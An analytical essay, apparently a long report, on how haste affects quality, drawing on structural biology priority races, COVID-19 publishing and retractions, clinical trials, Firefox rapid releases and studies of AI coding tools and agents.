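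Hill and Stein put the total cost of repair since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. They multiplied the number of repeat structures by the cost of producing one, which they varied from $80,000 to $160,000. The upper figure probably overstates the cost of racing, because it counts all 54,816 repeats. Only 20,420 of them improved quality and did not come from the race, and at the same unit costs those would total $1.6 billion to $3.3 billion. Even that may be too high, since better equipment would have led scientists to redo some structures anyway. The estimate leaves out any harm from waiting, but it also doesn't subtract the benefits of early release. Hill and Stein do not claim to know how much competition would be best for science.

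The defects could be repaired partly because they were visible. In Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* (2025), Hill notes that the quality measures appear on every protein's page. Anyone who might rely on a structure can see if its score is poor, and other teams can see where improvement is worthwhile. Most research carries no such score, so readers may not be able to tell a rushed result from a careful one.

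### Ways to make racing less harmful

*Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help* (Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan, 2021) describes a computer simulation of the same pressure. Simulated scientists compete to be first with a statistically significant result. Larger samples make a study more reliable but take longer to collect, which raises the risk that somebody else will publish first. Strategies that earn more credit spread through the population over time. When being first brought large rewards, the population drifted towards small samples and the average study became less informative, without any individual having to decide to be careless. A simulation can't establish how strong this effect is in real science. However, *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* (Tiokhin and Derex, 2019) reports a laboratory game in which competition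 also led human players to gather less information.

Two changes reduced the harm in the simulation. One was scoop protection, which gives more credit to whoever comes second. In the model of priority races, this brings c₂ closer to c₁. The journals eLife and PLOS Biology already offer scoop protection by considering papers whose main result a rival has recently published. Tiokhin calls it "no panacea" in Biocompare's *Scoop Protection Helps Ensure Reliability of Science*. One likely reason is that scientists who earn credit for each paper benefit from finishing papers quickly even with no rival.

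The other change was to make each study take longer to set up. If preparation takes six months, cutting data collection from two months to one shortens the whole project by only an eighth, so a small sample brings little advantage. If preparation takes a day, the same cut nearly halves the project. AI research agents can make studies much quicker to set up, which could strengthen the temptation to run small studies where researchers compete to be first.

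Structural biologists once limited racing by custom. When a team announced that it had crystallised a protein, other teams left it to work out the structure alone. In Hill and Stein's model, this is an efficient point to stop the race, because rivals are useful only while it is uncertain whether anyone can start the project. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer.

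### Haste with tools and skill held constant

Hill and Stein compared structures from the same year, when teams had access to broadly similar equipment and software. When they also compared projects led by the same senior scientist, the quality gap between high- and low-potential proteins was still about 0.5 standard deviations, so it can't be due mainly to careless scientists choosing important proteins. The difference in completion time was no longer statistically significant.

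Scientists' tools and skill stay roughly constant when they race to publish, so rivalry mainly changes how much care they choose to take. In the drift-diffusion model, this means lower caution with the same ability. Competition between AI developers could have a similar effect, but these results do not predict what happens when a better tool speeds up the work.

The structural genomics groups were the fastest teams in the data. They took about seven months on average from collecting the data to depositing a structure, compared with about 20 for ordinary laboratories, and their structures were at least as good. Their proteins were somewhat simpler, but they probably saved much of the time by seldom stopping to write a paper, which did little for the accuracy of the structure. When ordinary laboratories saved a few months on their most important proteins, they produced worse structures.

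## Pandemic research: faster papers, retractions and quality

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers rushed to produce findings that doctors could use, and journals took far less time over each paper. Haste could therefore have raised the number of errors per paper and also lowered the share that reviewers caught. This differs from a race to publish a protein structure, in which journals need not hurry even though the scientists do.

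*Methodological quality of COVID-19 clinical research* (Jung, Di Santo et al., 2021) compared early clinical papers on COVID-19 with pre-pandemic papers from the same journals. The median time from submission to acceptance was 13 days for the COVID-19 papers and 110 for the others. *Scientific publication speed and retractions of COVID-19 pandemic original articles* (Schonhaut et al.) found medians of 8 days for COVID-19 and 92 for human influenza among papers from 2020. Journals accepted 47% of those COVID-19 papers within a week and 19.5% within a day.

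These figures measure elapsed time, and nobody recorded how many hours the reviewers spent reading. Much of the 110 days may have been spent waiting, as with the code inspections at Lucent, and 13 days is long enough for a careful review. But one day is hardly enough for outside experts to read a paper, let alone for the authors to answer their objections.

### Counting retractions

Counting retractions is the obvious way to look for damage from faster publication. Three groups did this at different dates, using different databases: Peterson, Alexander and Nugent (2022, *COVID-19 article retractions in journals indexed in PubMed*); Cheng, Zhang and Li (2023, *Retractions relevant to COVID-19*); and Lippi and Mattiuzzi (2024, *Articles’ retraction during the pandemic*).

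| | Period | COVID-19 papers | Retractions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peterson and colleagues | November 2019 to August 2021 | 154,562 | 43 | 0.03% |
| Cheng and colleagues | Up to March 2022 | 538,121 | 218 | 0.04% |
| Lippi and Mattiuzzi | January 2020 to July 2024 | 613,126 | 794 | 0.13% |

The first two rates are close to 0.04%, a common estimate for research in general. An estimate from June 2020 was about twice as high and caused some alarm, but the rate fell as the number of papers grew. The third rate is higher partly because Lippi and Mattiuzzi searched for documents containing the word "retraction" or "retracted", which can also pick up retraction notices and articles about retractions. The same search gave 0.57% for cancer. *Retractions of COVID-19-Related Research Publications During and After the Pandemic* (Mattoon, Casadevall and Fang, 2025) found 244 retracted papers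 in PubMed, the main index of medical research.

Peterson and colleagues also counted retractions from the first 19 months of earlier outbreaks. They found two among 4,689 papers on H1N1 influenza, or 0.04%, and none for SARS, Ebola or Zika. The zeros are very weak evidence of a lower retraction rate, because those three outbreaks produced only 6,319 papers in total. At the COVID-19 rate, one would expect fewer than two retractions among that many papers, with about a one-in-six chance of none.

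Schonhaut et al. did find a much higher rate of retractions and withdrawals in COVID-19 research than in influenza research. They counted 82 among 31,319 COVID-19 research articles from 2020 (0.26%) and one among 4,287 on influenza (0.02%). But a single group of authors, publishing in one journal, accounted for 27 of the withdrawn papers, and the ratio could easily have been different because it depends on one influenza paper.

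### Why retractions are a poor measure of error

Journals have traditionally taken two or three years to retract a paper, so counts made during the pandemic missed most of the eventual retractions. *Characteristics of retracted research papers before and during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Furuse, 2024) shows how strong this effect is in a set of 24.5 million papers, whose retraction rate rose until 2019 and then appeared to fall. Furuse therefore compared fields over the same years. Infectious disease ranked 13th or lower for retraction rate among 18 disease categories throughout, including during the pandemic, and COVID-19 papers had a lower retraction rate than papers on tuberculosis, hepatitis C or influenza.

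The same problem distorts figures on how quickly journals retract papers. Peterson and colleagues found that COVID-19 retractions took 88 days on average in 2020 and 176 in 2021, and suggested that interest in checking the papers might have declined. A simpler explanation is that no COVID-19 paper in 2020 was old enough to have gone much longer before being retracted.

Comparing papers of the same age works only if readers look equally hard at every field, and they probably looked harder at COVID-19. *Characteristics of Retracted Research Articles About COVID-19 vs Other Topics* (Shi, Abritis and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2022) compared 138 retracted COVID-19 studies with 380 retracted medical studies on other subjects. It included only papers published since February 2020 and left out those from companies that sell fake manuscripts.

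| | COVID-19 | Other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 14.5% | 27.1% |
| Breaches of ethics or journal policy | 13.8% | 18.2% |
| Duplication or plagiarism | 10.9% | 18.9% |
| Fabricated or falsified data | 0% | 2.4% |
| Other concerns, or no reason given | 60.9% | 33.4% |
| Retracted within six months | 81.9% | 59.7% |

The COVID-19 group included 37 preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, and the other group had none. Preprints are easy to withdraw, but they can't explain the whole difference in how quickly papers were retracted. Even if all 37 were withdrawn within six months, at least 76 of the 101 journal articles (75%) were retracted in that time too. The retracted COVID-19 papers also had more experienced first authors, who had typically been publishing for nine years, compared with four in the other group. Shi and colleagues think that outsiders may have scrutinised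 COVID-19 research more closely.

If so, an ordinary retraction rate would imply unusually careful work. But editors busy with the pandemic may have failed to retract many weak papers, in which case the work was worse than the rate suggests.

Many retractions have nothing to do with error. Frampton, Woods and Scott (2021), in *Inconsistent and incomplete retraction of published research*, examined 46 COVID-19 papers that authors or journals had retracted by December 2020. Only four were retracted for errors in data or analysis. Seven were retracted for duplication or plagiarism, including four that journals had accidentally published twice, and nine to let the authors add new information. For 15 papers, nobody gave a reason. One team retracted an entire case report because it had wrongly described its patient as the first pregnant woman known to have died of COVID-19, although deleting one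 sentence would have fixed the mistake.

Mattoon and colleagues attribute 20.9% of the 244 retractions they studied to error and 18.4% to manipulation of peer review. More than half involved problems that journals could have found before publication, such as plagiarism or missing ethics approval. Better screening could catch more of these problems but would do little to find mistaken analyses.

### The Surgisphere papers

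The best-known pandemic retractions were of two papers in leading journals that relied on data from Surgisphere, a small American company that claimed to hold patient records from hundreds of hospitals around the world. The second paper studied hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that many doctors were giving to COVID-19 patients.

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 May | The New England Journal of Medicine publishes a study of heart disease, heart drugs and COVID-19 deaths |
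| 22 May | The Lancet publishes a study of about 96,000 patients linking hydroxychloroquine to a higher risk of death |
| 25 May | The World Health Organization announces a pause in the hydroxychloroquine part of Solidarity, its international treatment trial |
| 28 May | More than 100 researchers question the Lancet study in an open letter |
| 2–3 June | Both journals publish warnings about the papers, and the World Health Organization resumes the trial |
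| 4 June | Both journals retract the papers |

The critics had found that the Lancet paper reported more deaths in Australian hospitals than the country had officially recorded. Surgisphere then refused to give independent auditors its full data, and the other authors withdrew their support. Nagella and Madhugiri (2020) conclude in *Journal Retraction Rates and Citation Metrics* that both papers seem to have been based on completely fraudulent data.

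Thirteen days is a very short time in which to discover a problem like this, but the World Health Organization had acted on the Lancet paper within three days. Readers caught the problem partly because they could compare the paper with public figures. An invented dataset that matched the official totals would have been much harder to expose.

It is less clear that hurried reviewing was to blame. Reviewers seldom see raw data, so a slower review might also have let the papers through. The case does show that catching bad data depends heavily on how much attention a paper gets. The earlier paper also used Surgisphere's data, but it stayed in print for 34 days and was retracted only after the more controversial paper had drawn critics to the company.

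Retraction does not always end a paper's influence. Frampton and colleagues found that 27 of the 46 retracted papers they examined were still available online with no warning. Furuse describes a combined analysis that included several studies reporting benefits from ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, before those studies were retracted. When researchers removed the retracted and questionable data, the apparent benefit was no longer statistically significant.

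### Scoring the studies directly

An audit avoids most of the problems with using retractions to measure quality. Assessors score a sample of papers against the same checklist, however new or famous each paper is. The checklists cover weaknesses that make a wrong conclusion more likely, such as a poorly chosen comparison group, but the scores don't show whether a particular conclusion is wrong.

Jung and colleagues gathered 686 clinical studies of COVID-19 published by 14 May 2020. For 539 of them, they found a study of the same type in the same journal from about a year earlier. Two assessors independently scored each paper. Most of the papers were case series, which describe a group of patients without comparing them with anyone else, or cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time. The rest included case–control studies, which compare people who have a condition with people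 who don't, and studies of diagnostic tests.

| | COVID-19 papers | Earlier papers |
|---|---|---|
| Case series, average score out of 5 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| Cohort studies, average score out of 8 | 5.8 | 7.1 |
| Case–control studies, average score out of 8 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| Diagnostic studies with a low risk of bias | 23% | 45% |

Some of this gap was unavoidable. One checklist item is whether the researchers followed patients for long enough, and nobody could have followed a COVID-19 patient for a year by May 2020. Adding up the differences on each item shows that follow-up accounts for about 40% of the gap for case series and about 30% for cohort studies. The rest comes from items that the newness of the disease explains less well, such as how the researchers chose their patients and measured the outcome. Excluding case series, only 1.5% of the COVID-19 papers had a sample size calculated in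 advance, compared with 11.5% of the earlier ones.

Among the COVID-19 papers, case series and cohort studies that journals accepted in under 13 days scored lower than those that took longer. The other two kinds of study showed no clear difference, but there were far fewer of them. The lower scores don't show that quick reviewing weakened the studies, because researchers had chosen their patients and methods before submitting, and reviewers could only demand better analysis or reject the paper. Fast acceptance may have let more weak studies through, or journals may have accepted short, simple reports faster.

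Major journals published weak papers too. Quinn, Burton and colleagues (*Following the science?*, 2021) assessed 165 papers published in the first months of the pandemic by four of the most prestigious medical journals: The BMJ, JAMA, The Lancet and The New England Journal of Medicine. They judged 33% of the COVID-19 papers to have a low risk of bias, compared with 73% of the papers on other subjects. The COVID-19 studies had a median of 96 participants, against 815 for the others, and followed them for 4 weeks instead of 52.

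The type of study explains part of this difference. Only 11% of the COVID-19 papers were randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets which treatment, compared with 53% of the others. But even among observational studies, 32% of the COVID-19 papers had a low risk of bias, compared with 61% of the others. The journals had also retracted or seriously corrected 7 of the 54 COVID-19 papers (13%) and none of the others. That rate is over 300 times the retraction rate in the large databases, though it includes corrections and comes from some of the most closely read papers in medicine.

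Smith, DeVito and colleagues (2023) at Oxford reached a different result in *Estimating the effect of COVID-19 on trial design characteristics*. They compared the designs of 818 COVID-19 drug trials with those of a random sample of drug trials from 2019 and a second sample of earlier trials on similar conditions, such as pneumonia and influenza. They took the designs from public registers, where researchers enter them when they set up a trial.

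| Share of trials with | COVID-19 | Random sample | Similar conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A control group | 87% | 75% | 88% |
| Random allocation | 82% | 70% | 83% |
| Blinding | 45% | 46% | 61% |
| Registration before the start | 68% | 74% | 67% |

Blinding means that patients, doctors or assessors don't know who received which treatment. On these raw figures, COVID-19 trials used control groups and random allocation more often than the random sample of ordinary trials, and about as often as trials on similar conditions. After adjustment for factors such as the trial's phase, size and sponsor, the odds of having a control group were nearly twice as high for COVID-19 trials as for the random sample, but less than half as high as for trials on similar conditions. Smith and colleagues call their findings inconclusive, but say the study gives little support to the common belief that the pandemic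 made research design worse.

### Why the audits disagree

The Oxford study and the audits of published papers cover mostly different kinds of research. Smith and colleagues examined only drug trials, while Jung and colleagues found six randomised trials among their 686 papers. Researchers may have designed trials about as well as before while journals published large numbers of weak observational studies.

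The audits of published papers also took place very early. Any study published by May 2020 had to be finished in a few weeks, and such studies are usually small and simple. Better trials had begun by then but had few results. The register lists trials as soon as they are planned, so it doesn't have this bias towards quick work. It also covers a longer part of the pandemic, during which blinding and advance registration both became more common.

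A well-planned study can still turn out poorly if researchers in a hurry depart from the design they registered or recruit too few patients to learn anything. Smith and colleagues accept that this could make COVID-19 trials look better in the register than they turned out to be. They also criticise Jung and colleagues for not adjusting for other differences between the two sets of papers. That criticism applies less to Quinn and colleagues, who adjusted for the type of study, journal and funding and still found a large gap.

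Together, the audits suggest that the first wave of papers was probably weaker than usual, even after accounting for the type of study. They do not show how much of the weakness came from haste and how much from studying a disease that was only a few months old.

### Preprints and their published versions

Preprints became one of the main ways to share results in the pandemic, so researchers' first public versions can be compared with the versions journals published. Brierley, Nanni and colleagues (2022), in *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic*, compared both versions of 184 papers from the early months. A main conclusion changed substantially in 17.2% of the COVID-19 abstracts and 7.2% of the non-COVID-19 abstracts. Only one published abstract contradicted its earlier version. Most papers' figures and tables changed little, so reviewers seem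 not to have asked for many new experiments.

The higher rate for COVID-19 could mean that the preprints contained more mistakes, or that their authors had more new data to add. *Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints* suggests both may have mattered. It covered 139 studies of COVID-19 treatments and preventive measures, each with more than one version. In 21% of them, a result changed by at least 10% or crossed the usual threshold for statistical significance. But in a third of the comparisons where results changed, the number of patients had changed too.

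A small number of changes could also mean either that the preprints were accurate or that the reviewers were lenient. Brierley and colleagues could study only preprints that journals had published by the end of April 2020, which were 4% of those on COVID-19. This excluded papers that journals later rejected or that took a long time to fix.

Authors tended to withdraw seriously flawed preprints quickly. Frampton and colleagues found a median time to retraction of 10.5 days for preprints and 45.5 for journal articles, though they could establish the dates for only 26 papers. A larger study, described in Science Chronicle's *COVID-19 saw more retractions in science journals than preprints*, counted 40 retracted preprints and 143 retracted journal articles, with medians of 29 and 139 days. We can't tell from these totals which kind was more reliable without knowing how many papers of each kind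 there were. The difference in speed doesn't come entirely from better checking, because authors can take down a preprint themselves, while a journal usually has to investigate, and many of the journal retractions were for fake peer review or duplication.

Still, open criticism worked well in some prominent cases, though few preprints get as much attention as these did. When researchers in Delhi claimed in a preprint that the new coronavirus contained insertions from HIV, scientists left 135 comments on the preprint server, and the authors soon withdrew the paper.

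Fast publication also leaves old versions in circulation. *Reliability of citations of medRxiv preprints in articles published on COVID-19* found 51 cases in which a leading journal cited a preprint although a journal version was already available. In 21 of them, the data or conclusions had changed.

### Fast trials that held up

Some of the fastest pandemic research was also some of the most reliable. Britain's RECOVERY trial, run from the University of Oxford, enrolled its first patient in March 2020, nine days after its designers drafted the plan. It randomly assigned hospital patients to usual care alone or usual care plus one of several possible treatments, and mainly measured whether they were alive 28 days later.

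On 5 June, the day after the Lancet retracted the Surgisphere paper, the RECOVERY team announced that hydroxychloroquine did not save lives. In their full report, 27.0% of patients who received it died, compared with 25.0% of those who did not. On 16 June they announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. It reduced deaths from 25.7% to 22.9% overall, and from 41.4% to 29.3% among patients on ventilators. Later that year, a combined analysis of seven trials also found that steroids reduced deaths in critically ill patients.

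The trial's simple design saved time. Busy hospital staff filled in a short form, and the researchers took much of the remaining information from routine health records. The trial also did not use blinding, so patients and doctors knew who was receiving which drug. That would be a serious weakness in a study of pain or tiredness, where expectations can affect the answers, but it has little effect on a count of deaths. A checklist that records only whether a trial used blinding would not capture this difference.

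RECOVERY was also very large. A trial needs about 1,100 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drug that reduces deaths from 25% to 20%. The median COVID-19 trial in the Oxford study planned to enrol 100 people in total. Janiaud and colleagues (2020), in *The worldwide clinical trial research response to the COVID-19 pandemic*, counted almost 700 trials in the first 100 days and warned that most risked being abandoned. According to Jung and colleagues, one register listed 230 trials of hydroxychloroquine by the end of June. Many small trials competing for patients could not replace a few large ones, even if the small trials started quickly.

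A pandemic can speed up a trial without weakening it, because new patients arrive quickly. *Obstacles and Considerations Related to Clinical Trial Research During the COVID-19 Pandemic* points out that recruitment often determines how long a trial takes. The effect was even greater for vaccines, whose trials had to wait until enough volunteers had fallen ill. If a trial needs 160 cases among 20,000 unvaccinated volunteers, it takes 20 months when 0.04% of them fall ill each month, but only two months when 0.4% do. The amount of evidence is the same either way. In the drift-diffusion model, this is a higher rate of evidence, v, with no loss of caution.

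Pfizer and BioNTech began the main phase of their vaccine trial in late July 2020 and had their final result on effectiveness by mid-November. Of the 170 volunteers who developed COVID-19, 162 had received the placebo and 8 the vaccine, which means the vaccine prevented about 95% of cases. The companies saved time by starting to manufacture the vaccine before they knew whether it worked, which risked money but didn't affect the accuracy of the trial. Regulators saved more time by examining data as it arrived. The American regulator still insisted that at least half of the volunteers be followed for two months after their last dose.

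Those two months were enough to find common side effects, but a trial of about 43,000 people could not reliably detect very rare ones. Doctors did not recognise the small risk of heart inflammation, mostly in young men, until 2021, after millions of people had been vaccinated.

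## Software: rapid releases and code written with AI

Some software faults, like the rarest side effects of a vaccine, appear only after millions of people have used the product. They are easier to study than side effects because developers' tools keep detailed records. A version-control system stores every change to the code with its author and date. A crash reporter alerts developers when the program fails, and a bug tracker records when people report faults and when developers fix them. Researchers can therefore measure speed, failures and repairs in the same project, without waiting for a journal to publish a correction.

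Many projects have also deliberately sped up, first by releasing more often and more recently by using AI to write code, so researchers can compare the same project before and after. The records capture browser crashes but miss faults that nobody notices, which can include a wrong figure on the screen.

### Firefox's switch to six-week releases

Until March 2011, Mozilla released a major version of its Firefox web browser about once a year. It then began releasing one every six weeks, partly to compete with Google's Chrome. *Understanding the impact of rapid releases on software quality* (Khomh, Adams and colleagues, 2014) compared 36 public versions from before and after the switch, using crash reports from 2010 and 2011 and the bug reports linked to them.

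Mozilla's rapid releases each contained far fewer new features than a yearly release, so developers did not have to fit a year's work into six weeks. They added new code to a test version with about 100,000 users. Every six weeks the code moved to a version with more users, first about a million, then about 10 million, and finally the public version, with more than 100 million. A change therefore reached the public 12 to 18 weeks after a developer added it. Four versions were in this pipeline at any time.

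Khomh and colleagues found no significant difference in the number of crash-related bugs reported per day after a release, or in the number of crashes per day. A comparison of 36 versions could miss a moderate difference, but there was no sign of the flood of bugs that critics had feared. Other measures did change:

| | Yearly releases | Six-week releases |
|---|---|---|
| Median time the browser had been running when it crashed | 11 minutes | 6 minutes |
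| Median time to fix a bug found after release | 16 days | 6 days |
| Share of those bugs fixed | At least half in almost every version | Less than half in every version |

Under the six-week cycle, crashes were no more frequent overall, but they came sooner after people opened the browser. One Mozilla engineer suspected conflicts between changes that separate teams had developed in parallel, since about 30 such projects were active at a time. Another attributed the earlier crashes mainly to large changes in Firefox 4, the last release before the six-week cycle. If that is right, the new cycle was not the main cause.

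The median repair time overstates the improvement because it covers only the bugs that developers fixed. One of the engineers explained that the hardest bugs, which could take weeks of careful work, were now moved to later releases. Leaving out the slowest repairs lowers the median even if nobody works faster. The six-week versions were also the newest, so their slowest repairs may not have appeared in the data yet, just as retractions of recent papers look quick because the slower ones have not happened yet.

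### Fewer kinds of test

In *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing*, Mäntylä, Adams and colleagues studied records of 312,502 runs of 1,547 mostly manual Firefox tests between 2006 and 2012. In one test, a person visits two web pages, presses the Back and Forward buttons, and checks that the right pages appear. After Mozilla switched to rapid releases, the median number of test runs per day rose from 51 to 127, but testers were repeating a much smaller set of tests. They ran nearly 1,100 different tests on Firefox 4, about 270 on Firefox 5 and about 100 on Firefox 12.

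The number of recorded testers fell even more sharply, from 6,010 for the yearly releases to 105 for the six-week ones, although the first count covers about five years and the second little more than one. Mozilla nearly doubled its team of contractors to keep up. A Mozilla engineer considered the narrower focus a great strength, because the team could examine a few risky areas in depth. But the engineer also said the smaller group of testers represented the public less well, so Mozilla often heard about problems only after a release.

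This kind of testing probably catches more of the faults that resemble earlier ones and fewer of the unexpected ones. But testing narrowed less than the records suggest, because Mozilla had moved its tests of foreign-language versions to automated systems that the records don't cover, and had begun to divide the operating systems it tested among successive test versions.

Developers were also making more changes per day after the switch, so a steady number of reported bugs could mean fewer bugs per change, or that Mozilla was slower to confirm them. Khomh and colleagues left unconfirmed reports out of their count, and by August 2011 Mozilla had about 2,600 bug reports that nobody had touched for five months. The number of crashes per day didn't rise either, and it is better evidence because the browser reports crashes automatically.

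### Small batches and quick feedback

Releasing software in small batches makes mistakes easier to trace and undo, but does not by itself prevent them. If 1% of changes contain a serious fault, a yearly release of 1,000 changes contains about ten faults, and ten releases of 100 changes each also contain about ten in total. But when a failure appears after a release of 100 changes, developers have a tenth as many changes to check, and they wrote the code recently enough to remember it. They can also withdraw the release without losing a year's work.

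Quick repairs then limit how many faults users face at once. On average:

faults in use = new faults per day × average days until repair

Suppose a team releases two faults a day and takes 16 days to repair each one, so that 32 are unrepaired at any time. If shorter testing doubles the number of new faults to four a day but repairs take only six days, the number unrepaired falls to 24. Repairs help only people who install them. In *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?*, an earlier version of the Firefox study, Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues found that people also moved to new versions sooner after the switch to a six-week cycle, so fewer kept using old ones with known security holes.

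This calculation assumes that somebody notices every fault. If 5% go unnoticed, the team adds about 37 hidden faults a year at the slower pace and 73 at the faster one, and repairing known faults quickly does not reduce either number.

Frequent releases can also make developers less hasty. A feature that missed a yearly release might wait another 12 months, so its developers had a strong reason to include it unfinished. Missing a six-week release delays a feature by only six weeks. The Mozilla engineers said that people had less incentive to cram in unfinished work and could more easily switch off a doubtful feature during testing. Scoop protection similarly reduces the penalty scientists face for being late.

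Surveys of the wider industry found a similar pattern. DORA, a research group at Google Cloud, has studied software teams for more than a decade. In the foreword to its 2025 report, *State of AI-assisted Software Development*, Gene Kim, who worked on the early surveys, recalls that by 2013 they had linked reliability with much smaller and more frequent releases. Teams also needed automated tests and systems whose parts they could change independently. The surveys can't easily show whether frequent releases made teams reliable or whether teams were able to release often because they were already reliable.

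### Projects that adopted Cursor

AI coding tools also increase speed, by helping developers write more code in the same time. Cursor, one of the most popular, is a code editor with a built-in AI assistant that can change many files at once and run tests. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) identified 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor and 1,380 similar projects that had not. The study dated each adoption by when a Cursor settings file first appeared in the project's public history.

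They compared the two groups using difference-in-differences, a method that removes the change that would probably have happened anyway. For example, if the number of warnings in a project's code rises 43% after it adopts Cursor, while the number in similar projects without Cursor rises 10% over the same months, the method attributes a 30% increase to Cursor, because 1.43 divided by 1.10 is 1.3. Permanent differences between the projects cancel out, as do trends that affect all of them.

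The method is reliable only if both groups would have changed alike without Cursor. To make this more plausible, He and colleagues matched projects on programming language and activity over the previous six months, and found no significant difference in trends before adoption. But developers might adopt Cursor just as they begin an ambitious new feature. The estimated effect of Cursor would then include growth that the feature would have brought anyway.

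In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as expected, but the gain disappeared after two months. The number of warnings stayed about 30% higher than expected on average, and the complexity of the code about 41% higher.

These two measures come from SonarQube, a program that scans code without running it. A warning marks a possible bug, security weakness or maintenance problem, though some warnings are false alarms. The complexity score estimates how hard the code is for a person to understand. Neither measure counts failures, and the complexity score doesn't show whether the code works correctly. But complexity could lead to failures later, because reviewers are more likely to miss mistakes in code they struggle to understand.

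Warnings and complexity are also totals for the whole project, so they tend to rise as the project grows. When He and colleagues held the amount of code constant in a second analysis, adding lines faster had no significant effect on either measure. Cursor itself raised complexity by about 9% but had no significant effect on warnings.

Code written quickly seems to have had about as many warnings per line as code written slowly. Cursor mainly raised the number of outputs, N, and left the number of errors per output, p, roughly unchanged, at least as far as warnings can measure it. But because writing faster gave the projects more code, reviewers had more possible faults to deal with.

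The extra warnings and complexity also seemed to slow later work, but probably not enough to explain why the speed gain vanished. The researchers estimate that either would have had to increase severalfold to cancel the gain. A more likely explanation is that many developers tried Cursor and then stopped using it. Projects that kept editing their Cursor settings continued to produce more code, and their warnings and complexity rose more than average.

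Most of the adoptions happened between August 2024 and March 2025, and the data end in August 2025, so the results describe the AI tools of 2024 and 2025. Newer models may write better code, and many of Anthropic's staff believe they do. The projects were also mostly small, and half had three contributors or fewer. A company with required code reviews and a testing team might have caught more of the problems.

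### Autonomous agents and written instructions

An assistant in an editor works alongside a developer, whereas a coding agent can finish a whole task alone and submit the result for approval. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applied almost the same method to projects that had begun to accept work from agents, mostly in spring and summer 2025. In 401 of these projects, agents were the first AI tool to leave a visible trace. Another 117 had already used an AI editor such as Cursor.

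| Average change after adopting agents | Agents were the first AI tool | An AI editor came first |
|---|---|---|
| Commits (saved changes) | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Warnings | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Complexity | +35% | +43% |

Projects that already used an AI editor gained no lasting speed from agents, but their code still became more complex. If agents caused the increase, they did not do so by speeding up development. However, the code was already unusually complex two months before the first agent's work appeared, so something else may have driven part of the increase. The estimates for this group are also less certain because only 73 comparison projects were available.

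The averages combine projects that supervise their agents differently. Some projects keep written instructions alongside the code, which agents read before they start. A file might tell an agent to follow certain naming rules or to run an automatic style check before reporting a task as finished. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) sorted the same projects by whether they had such files, and repeated the analysis for projects where agents were the first AI tool.

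| Average change after adopting agents | No instructions | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | +53% | +27% |
| Warnings | +24% | +14% |
| Lines added | +48% | +69% |

Projects with instructions added more code but accumulated fewer problems. The study is only weak evidence that the instructions were responsible. If the two groups are treated as independent, the gap in complexity is about 1.3 times its standard error and the gap in warnings about 0.8 times, so either could easily be due to chance. If the instructions were responsible, a few pages of text would lower p with very little effort and without slowing anybody down.

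The projects with instructions were also much more popular and active than those without, and their developers may have reviewed code more strictly or used better models. The researchers looked for the files in November 2025, after the projects had adopted agents, so some teams may have written their instructions only once the work was going well. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues present the result as a hypothesis to test. In a separate set of company projects, they found that teams never revised 74% of such files after adding them, which suggests that few teams improve the instructions when an agent makes a mistake.

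### Failed releases in DORA's surveys

DORA's surveys come closer to measuring failures than counts of warnings do. They cover throughput (how quickly changes reach users) and instability (how often releases go wrong). Instability combines the share of releases that need immediate repair with the share that teams make only because of an earlier incident. Both are proportions, so releasing more often doesn't by itself raise them.

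In the 2024 survey, each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated drop of 1.5% in throughput and 7.2% in stability, according to *AI Impact Brief*, a marketing page about the surveys. In the 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people, teams that used more AI had higher throughput, but their releases were still less stable.

The change in throughput may partly reflect better tools and more practice with them. It may also reflect a change in method. *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025) mentions that the group moved from four measures of delivery to five. Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that it was no surprise that throughput improved before stability, because teams always face pressure to move faster. In both years respondents described their own teams, and teams that adopt AI eagerly may take more risks in general.

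Larger batches could explain why releases failed more often even though code written with Cursor had no more warnings per line. If 5% of releases fail and a team doubles the amount of code in each one, nearly 10% will fail with code of the same quality. *AI Impact Brief* quotes Laura Tacho, who attributes the added risk to this growth in batch size rather than to poor code.

The studies of open-source projects give this explanation some support. Lines added rose by more than the number of commits, which implies about 25% more code per commit after projects adopted Cursor, and about 30% more where agents were the first AI tool. Projects that already had an AI editor showed no such increase. A commit is only one part of a release, so this evidence is indirect. If larger batches are the main problem, teams could avoid much of it by dividing AI-written code into smaller releases. Sev (2026) gives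 the same advice in *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there*, based on the 2025 survey's finding that teams working in small batches had less friction and better products.

DORA (2026) has since published a guide to the financial return on AI coding tools, based on its earlier research. InfoQ (2026) reports that in the guide's sample calculation, the share of failing changes rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI, at a cost of $344,000 in downtime. These percentages are assumptions, not measurements.

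### Newer records from 2026

The volume of code has kept growing. AI more than doubled the number of code changes Spotify accepted each month, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). In response, Spotify revised its testing and monitoring, made it easier to undo many changes, and automated more of its maintenance.

CircleCI, which sells automated testing, has records from many teams. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, published in its newsletter Confident Commit (2026), reports that at the start of 2026 developers were struggling with oversized AI-written changes and repeated test failures. The success rate of automated checks on main branches, the shared copies of the code that teams release from, had fallen to a five-year low. By August, when the company analysed more than 22 million sets of checks, the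 rate had recovered, and developers were repairing broken main branches sooner.

Most teams, however, were not releasing software any faster. Activity on unfinished side branches had grown 40% since the first quarter, and reviewing and combining this work had become the bottleneck. Some of the recovery may therefore have come from holding code back until somebody had time to check it.

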